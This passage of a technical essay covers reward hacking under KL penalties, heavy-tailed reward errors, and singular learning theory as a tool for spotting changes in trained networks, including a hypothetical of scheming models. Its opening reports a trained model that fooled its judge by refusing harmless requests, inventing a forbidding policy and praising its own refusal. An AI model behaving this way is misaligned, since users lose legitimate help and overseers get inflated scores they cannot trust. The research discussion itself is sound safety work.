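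Another replication found a weakness in the design itself, which is that the gold judge can be fooled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller models to imitate its grades. When the smaller judges graded without reasoning first, the gold score rose and then fell, as before. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. When the judges reasoned before grading, the gold score kept climbing. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one trained model had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high marks. So did GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark of creative writing, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash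 about 90% of the time.

Gao and colleagues had anticipated that the laws might break down once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their models were too weak to do. A gold model is still a proxy for people's judgments, so a curve that never turns down may only mean that the trained model exploits errors in both the reward model and the gold model.

Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs because it brought no improvement. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), some other recent training projects also omit it.

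### When a small divergence guarantees nothing

The limit σ√(2K) depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers reward models that occasionally make enormous errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with positive a. The paper proves that if the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail, models can have arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence.

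The proof constructs such a model by moving a little probability far into the tail. Suppose the starting model writes an answer scoring above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Its average score is 1.5. Let a new model write answers scoring above some threshold t with probability 10/t, and otherwise answer as the starting model does.

| Threshold t | Starting chance of a higher score | New chance | Divergence (nats) | Divergence if the starting chance were e^(−t) |
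|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.000034 | 10.0 |

The new model's average score is about 16.5 in every row, eleven times what it was. If the high-scoring answers are gibberish, true quality has not improved, because the other answers keep their old proportions relative to one another. The last column shows that the divergence needed depends on the tail of the score distribution. When extreme scores are exponentially rare, the same increase in average score requires a divergence of about 10 nats, however far out the threshold lies.

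Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without limit. They therefore tested whether scores from two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were light-tailed. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked light-tailed for the smaller model, but were ambiguous for the larger one.

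Samples of that size can't reveal a one-in-a-billion answer, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an ordinary score of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. This string at least offers no route to the failure in the theorem, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

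These results don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. For example, a reward model's largest errors might be on long, padded answers, which people dislike. Mild optimisation would then mostly find good answers, but strong optimisation would find the padded ones, and true reward would fall without any heavy tail.

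The theorem also shows only that bad models with a small divergence exist. Training may never produce them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing. Developers can rule out the failure the theorem describes by capping the reward. But if the large values are real, the cap removes the incentive to reach them. A trading program whose reward stops rising at a profit of $1,000 gets no more reward for a profit of $1 million.

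Other researchers have changed the penalty instead. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes making a rare answer common much more heavily than KL divergence does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider family called Rényi divergences. For the three models in the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2, a close relative of chi-squared, is 11.5, 16.1 and 20.7 nats, so it rises as KL divergence shrinks toward zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting such a divergence also limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy tails.

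In their experiments, the new penalties kept proxy and gold scores in better agreement than the KL penalty did. But in one set of experiments they had to create the heavy tails by raising rewards to powers as high as the tenth, because open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The condition for failure is exact, but nobody has yet shown that a deployed system meets it.

### Divergence and harm

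The derivation of direct preference optimisation, the simple curve used to extrapolate from 6 nats to 10, and the precise statement of when the penalty fails all depend on KL divergence. But these results concern changes in probability, and the size of such a change does not determine how much harm it does.

Suppose an assistant used British and American spelling equally often, and training makes it always use British spelling. The divergence is 0.69 nats. If training instead raises the chance that it deletes a customer's database from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence is 0.006 nats, less than a hundredth as much. A penalty on divergence would discourage the spelling change far more than the increased risk of deletion.

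The Boltzmann formula doesn't fix this, because its standard is the starting model. If that model has a bad tendency that doesn't lower the reward model's score, the penalty helps preserve it. A developer who wants to know whether training has made deletions more likely has to test for deletions. If deletions occur in one task in a thousand, a test of a hundred tasks would miss them about nine times in ten.

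## Test a borrowed quantity on trained networks, with free energy in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s, describes the weights that produce a network's answers, whereas KL divergence describes how training changes those answers. The theory's central quantity is the Bayesian free energy, −ln p(data), which is the constant term in the Bayesian version of the free energy identity. Watanabe proved a formula for how this quantity grows with the amount of data, and researchers have since tried to measure the formula's terms in trained networks.

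### Why ordinary statistics fails for networks

A straight line fitted to data has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, and changing either one changes the line. Near the best fit, the loss rises in every direction, like the sides of a bowl. The range of plausible values for each parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of data points, n, grows. With d parameters, the volume of plausible settings shrinks in proportion to n^(−d/2), which adds (d/2) ln n, the usual statistical penalty for complexity, to the free energy.

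Neural networks don't satisfy the premise, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Only the product matters, so a = 2 and b = 3 give the same predictions as a = 1 and b = 6, and no amount of data can distinguish them. If the right product is zero, the best settings form two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0, and the loss around the crossing isn't bowl-shaped. Statisticians call such models singular.

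For singular models, Watanabe proved that the free energy of a region of weights is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss per data point at the best setting in the region and λ is the learning coefficient. The formula leaves out smaller terms and becomes exact only as n grows without limit.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ for a single trained network using the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the network's own. As ε falls, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The table gives three examples with two weights, u and v.

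| Rise in loss near the best setting | λ | Volume left when the tolerance falls to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1/16 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| u²v⁴ | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The first row is the ordinary case, where λ is half the number of parameters. In the second, u and v can change in opposite directions without affecting the loss, so only one direction counts toward λ. With n data points, the posterior can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n. The plausible volume is therefore about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ ln n. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a volume at one threshold, whereas λ describes how fast the volume shrinks as the threshold falls.

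### What a phase transition means here

Suppose one region of weights has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, and another has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 10. The second fits better, but its weights have to be set more precisely. If the terms the formula leaves out are equal for both regions, the posterior divides its probability between them as follows.

| Data points | Free energy of the simple region | Free energy of the complex region | Probability of the complex region |
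|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 149.1 | almost 0 |
| 3,000 | 316.0 | 320.1 | 2% |
| 3,232 | 339.4 | 339.4 | 50% |
| 3,500 | 366.3 | 361.6 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 892.1 | almost 100% |

The preference switches at about 3,200 data points, where 0.02n = 8 ln n. The exact number depends on the omitted terms. If they favoured the simple region by 5 nats, the switch would come nearly 300 data points later.

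Researchers call this switch a phase transition because a gradual change in one quantity causes an abrupt change of state, as when water freezes. Here the quantity is the number of data points, and the state is a probability distribution over weights. The formula doesn't imply that a network will jump from one region to the other during training, or that it will suddenly gain an ability.

### How researchers estimate λ

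Nobody can calculate the volume around a large network directly. Lau and colleagues instead sample settings near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

e^(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

The first term favours settings with a low loss, and the second keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate of λ is nβ times the average rise in loss over the samples, with β usually set to 1/ln n. For a single weight, the estimate is 1/2 if the loss rises as w² and 1/4 if it rises as w⁴, as the volume definition requires. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics draws the samples by taking small training steps with added random noise and a pull back towards w*.

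Choosing γ, the strength of the pull, takes judgement. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) recommends a value that lets the samples cover the whole basin around w* but not neighbouring basins.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but can only compute linear functions. The exact λ is known for these networks, and the estimates matched it in networks with up to 100 million weights. In ResNet18, an image classifier, larger training steps, smaller batches of data and more momentum all lowered the estimated λ and raised accuracy on new images, even though the training loss was near zero in most runs. But the true λ of ResNet18 is unknown, so its estimates are meaningful only relative to one another. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that without known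 values it can be hard to tell whether sampling has run long enough.

### A prediction that came true, and one that training ignored

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested Watanabe's formula on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. Its weights amount to six arrows in a plane, and good solutions arrange the arrows as regular polygons. A pentagon leaves out one input, with a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7. A hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon needs precise values for three more parameters, two for the extra arrow and one for an offset, and each adds 1/2 to λ.

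From these values, Chen and colleagues predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 data points. They then sampled the posterior for ten datasets of each size, and the switch came between 600 and 700. This test satisfies the sixth check, because λ came from geometry and the posterior could have switched at a different size. Below 400 data points, their method for classifying the polygons was too uncertain to test the formula.

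Chen and colleagues also trained the network in the ordinary way on 1,000 data points. The loss stayed level for long periods at the values of known polygons, and each sudden drop came with a rise in the estimated λ. But they never saw training move from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the posterior prefers hexagons with that much data. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that whenever training jumps between two solutions, the posterior also switches between them at some number of data points. Most of the jumps they saw fit this hypothesis, but the analysis was inconclusive for two.

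### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. They split training into stages at the points where the estimates briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model.

| Training steps | What they found |
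|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some parts of the model start attending to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Other parts complete an "induction circuit", which continues patterns seen earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change |

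An induction circuit lets a model that has read "Harry Potter" once predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". Interpretability researchers already knew about this circuit, so it is encouraging that it appeared within stages drawn from λ alone. A second model, trained on regression problems, also had five stages, and again nothing changed significantly in the last one. Other training runs divided into similar stages.

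Some matches could be luck, because Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes after drawing the boundaries, and a model changes in many ways during training. A stricter test would use the estimates from a new run to predict when a circuit forms before anyone looks for it. Hoogland and colleagues also say they have not shown a causal link. The estimated λ fell in the third stage, but in the theory's standard examples, such as the one with 3,232 data points, λ rises as the loss falls. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but there is no full theory of such stages yet.

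### Susceptibilities and a biased reward model

Work since 2025 has relied more on susceptibility, another quantity from physics. A magnet's susceptibility is how much its magnetisation responds to an outside field. For a network, the field is a small change in the training data, and the response is the change in some average over the sampled weights, such as the average loss on a benchmark. Counting one training example more heavily makes weights with low loss on that example more probable. If those weights tend to do badly on the benchmark, the average benchmark loss rises. The susceptibility is therefore minus the covariance between the loss on the example and the loss on the benchmark, and researchers can estimate it for every example without retraining the network.

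*Structural Inference* (2025) applied this to small language models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calculated 780,000 sets of susceptibilities for a model with 14 million weights and found that they fall into clusters, including ones for the starts of sentences, mathematics and code-like syntax.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, ran the calculation in reverse. Their 9-billion-parameter reward model preferred long, heavily formatted answers. They looked for ways to reweight its 74,508 training pairs that would reduce this bias, then retrained it on the reweighted pairs. In the "hard" part of their benchmark, the wrong answer is longer or more formatted than the right one. In the "easy" part, the right answer is longer or more formatted.

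| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy comparisons | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Same style on both sides | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard comparisons | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Whole benchmark | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| A second benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The bias fell sharply, but overall accuracy did not improve. Reweighting the pairs by length alone did far worse, so the susceptibilities contained information beyond length. The same weightings reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a model from another family.

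As a severe side effect, accuracy fell from 96% to 52% on easy comparisons where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a needless refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by experiment. A finer target then raised accuracy on the whole benchmark by 1.7 points but lowered it on the second benchmark by 4.3 points.

Wang and colleagues used the same benchmark to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted the second benchmark when choosing their settings, so there is still no fully independent test. The success is also not evidence for Watanabe's formula, because the covariance rule holds for any smooth family of probability distributions and the method never uses λ ln n.

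### A billion weights and a known circuit

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the geometry of a larger model, Pythia-1B, with a circuit they had identified separately. They found that 26 of the model's 144 components help it close nested brackets. They measured how much removing each component changed the predictions, and how steeply the loss rose around that component's weights, at 154 points in training.

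Changes in the total steepness correlated with changes in the effect of removing a component, with a median correlation of 0.51. But when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's removal effect with the median over all components, the correlation was still 0.50, so most of the relationship reflects a trend across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component. Its correlation with changes in the removal effect was 0.47 for components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows stronger along directions that are already constrained, so the count barely changes.

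Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained network's neighbourhood. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this left the samples almost uninfluenced by the data. When they restricted the samples to weight settings that preserve the predictions, ordinary bowl-shaped curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. The count also kept rising as they distinguished smaller differences in loss, so it never settled on a single value of λ.

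At the end of training, estimates of λ ranked the components similarly to how removing them did on artificial strings of brackets, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.16 on brackets in natural text, for which the researchers had not identified the circuit. The study covers one model and one task, but it's the most direct test so far of whether this geometry reveals a mechanism in a language model of that size.

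### Why proponents connect this with alignment

In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared AI with the steam engine, which engineers used before they had the science needed to prevent disasters. Proponents hope the theory will help in two ways, the first of which is detection. A developer who doesn't know what to look for could track λ during training and examine the model whenever λ changes. The estimate would show only that something had changed, so someone would still have to find out whether the new structure was harmless arithmetic or a tendency to deceive.

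The second is prediction. *Patterning* (2026) emphasises that λ determines which of several solutions with equal loss the posterior favours. The earlier Boltzmann calculation gave odds between honest models and schemers that more data could not change, because it treated every network in a class as having exactly the same loss. Watanabe's formula also covers the parameter settings with slightly higher loss around each solution, which data rule out faster where λ is larger. Nobody has measured λ for either solution, but if it were 50 for the honest one and 55 for the schemer, each doubling of the data would multiply the odds in favour of honesty by 2⁵ = 32. If the values were swapped, each doubling would favour the schemer by the same factor.

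### Objections about training and about data

The formula describes Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to the stages of ordinary training is only conjectured. Skalse (2023) criticizes the theory in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* but doesn't consider this difference a serious problem, because gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who worked on most of the experiments above, suspects that the difference is larger than Skalse thinks.

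Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Watanabe's theorem fixes the number of weights and lets the data grow without limit, but real networks have so many weights that they may be far from that limit. The theorem also depends on directions being exactly flat. Suppose the loss rises as w⁴ + 0.000001w². With fewer than about a trillion data points, the first term dominates and the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4, which is the value an experimenter would measure. The theorem describes the limit, where the second term dominates and λ is 1/2.

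Vaintrob gives the example of networks that learn clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. A separate theory correctly predicts their free energy from the distribution of each neuron's weights, without using any singularity. Vaintrob admires the experiments but thinks researchers should describe them as thermodynamic measurements of networks, since they would be just as useful if the singular limit never applied.

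Murfet thinks only experiments can settle whether the limit is a good guide. The toy model supports the formula at several hundred data points, but Murfet accepts that the question is open for large language models. Vaintrob's proposal fits the evidence better for now, since the most practical result, the repaired reward model, doesn't depend on the limit.

### From low λ to good behaviour

Skalse's main objection is that a low λ need not mean a simple function. Which functions a learner tends to learn depends on how its weights map to functions, and Watanabe's theorem holds whether that mapping is good or bad. Skalse's example is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials up to x⁴, where each coefficient is a product of one to five weights. Skalse says that x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler curves through the same data point.

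The arithmetic of this example is wrong. Given data at enough different inputs, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, so every curve has λ = 5/2. With a single input, every curve has λ = 1/2. But Skalse's point holds in a simpler case, a learner with one weight w that computes (1 − w³)x². At w = 1 it computes zero everywhere, and the loss near that setting rises as (w − 1)², so λ is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes x², and the loss rises as w⁶, so λ is only 1/6, even though x² is the more complicated function.

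Murfet agreed that such learners exist and separated two questions. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how any model with more parameters than data points can predict new cases well, but it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so on real problems. Murfet conceded that some writing about the theory had given readers the impression that it did. Murfet sees its present value in studying phase transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse also expects it to be useful there.

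Another reader tried to fill the gap by arguing that simple data do lead to a low λ. If a network with three neurons generated the data, a network with four has one more than it needs, so it can fit the data in more ways, which lowers λ. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles a small network. That assumption may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Drawing conclusions about a model's values takes a further step, because the simplest behaviour that fits the training data may not be what the trainers intended. The same problem comes up in the debate about scheming.

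### Cognitive work

Murfet takes the physics further in the essay *Cognitive Work and AI Safety*, which defines cognitive work as directed changes in the world's information that are unlikely to happen by chance. A data centre supplies cognitive work much as a power station supplies physical work. A trained model's weights are very unlikely to arise by chance, so the essay describes them as having low entropy, like a boulder that someone has pushed up a hill. Murfet suggests that people can control their surroundings only within a certain range of complexity and speed, just as they can live only within a certain range of temperatures. Enough cognitive work might cause a phase transition to an order that machines maintain and people don't understand, even if no single system is misaligned.

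A sceptical reader asked what laws correspond to those of thermodynamics, and pointed out that anyone can copy an algorithm. Copying a file of weights takes hardly any effort, whereas pushing a second boulder takes as much effort as pushing the first. The reader also imagined a model trained on labels from a cryptographic random number generator. Its training involves as much optimisation as a useful model's, and its weights are just as unlikely to arise by chance, but it can't do anything useful. Low entropy in the weights therefore doesn't measure what a model can do.

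Murfet replied that the laws are those of information theory. He compared the useless model to a power station made of dark matter, whose energy nobody can connect to a machine. A model does work for someone only if a chain of mutual information links their question to its answer. For example, if a chemistry student thinks four answers are equally likely and the model rules out two, the student's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1.

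This definition is better because it can be measured, but it replaces the entropy of the weights with a different quantity. Like KL divergence, it doesn't measure harm, since ruling out two answers removes 1 bit whether the question is about baking powder or nerve gas. A model that convinces the student of a wrong answer still removes both bits.

Another reader argued that cognitive work is literally work, because reducing entropy during training requires a minimum amount of energy. That minimum exists but is tiny. Resetting one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the minimum for a billion 16-bit weights is less than a ten-billionth of a joule. It is also the same for any two models of equal size, however much they differ in ability.

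Murfet presented the essay as another way to talk about AI safety, and said in the discussion that it had no mathematical model behind it yet and could turn into empty slogans if people used it carelessly. In the essay, Murfet warns that many fast AI systems acting together could create patterns that people can't follow or control. The best evidence Murfet cites is research on stock markets, where trading programs produced new kinds of price swings too fast for people to react to. Researchers found those swings in records of prices and times, without measuring any cognitive work.
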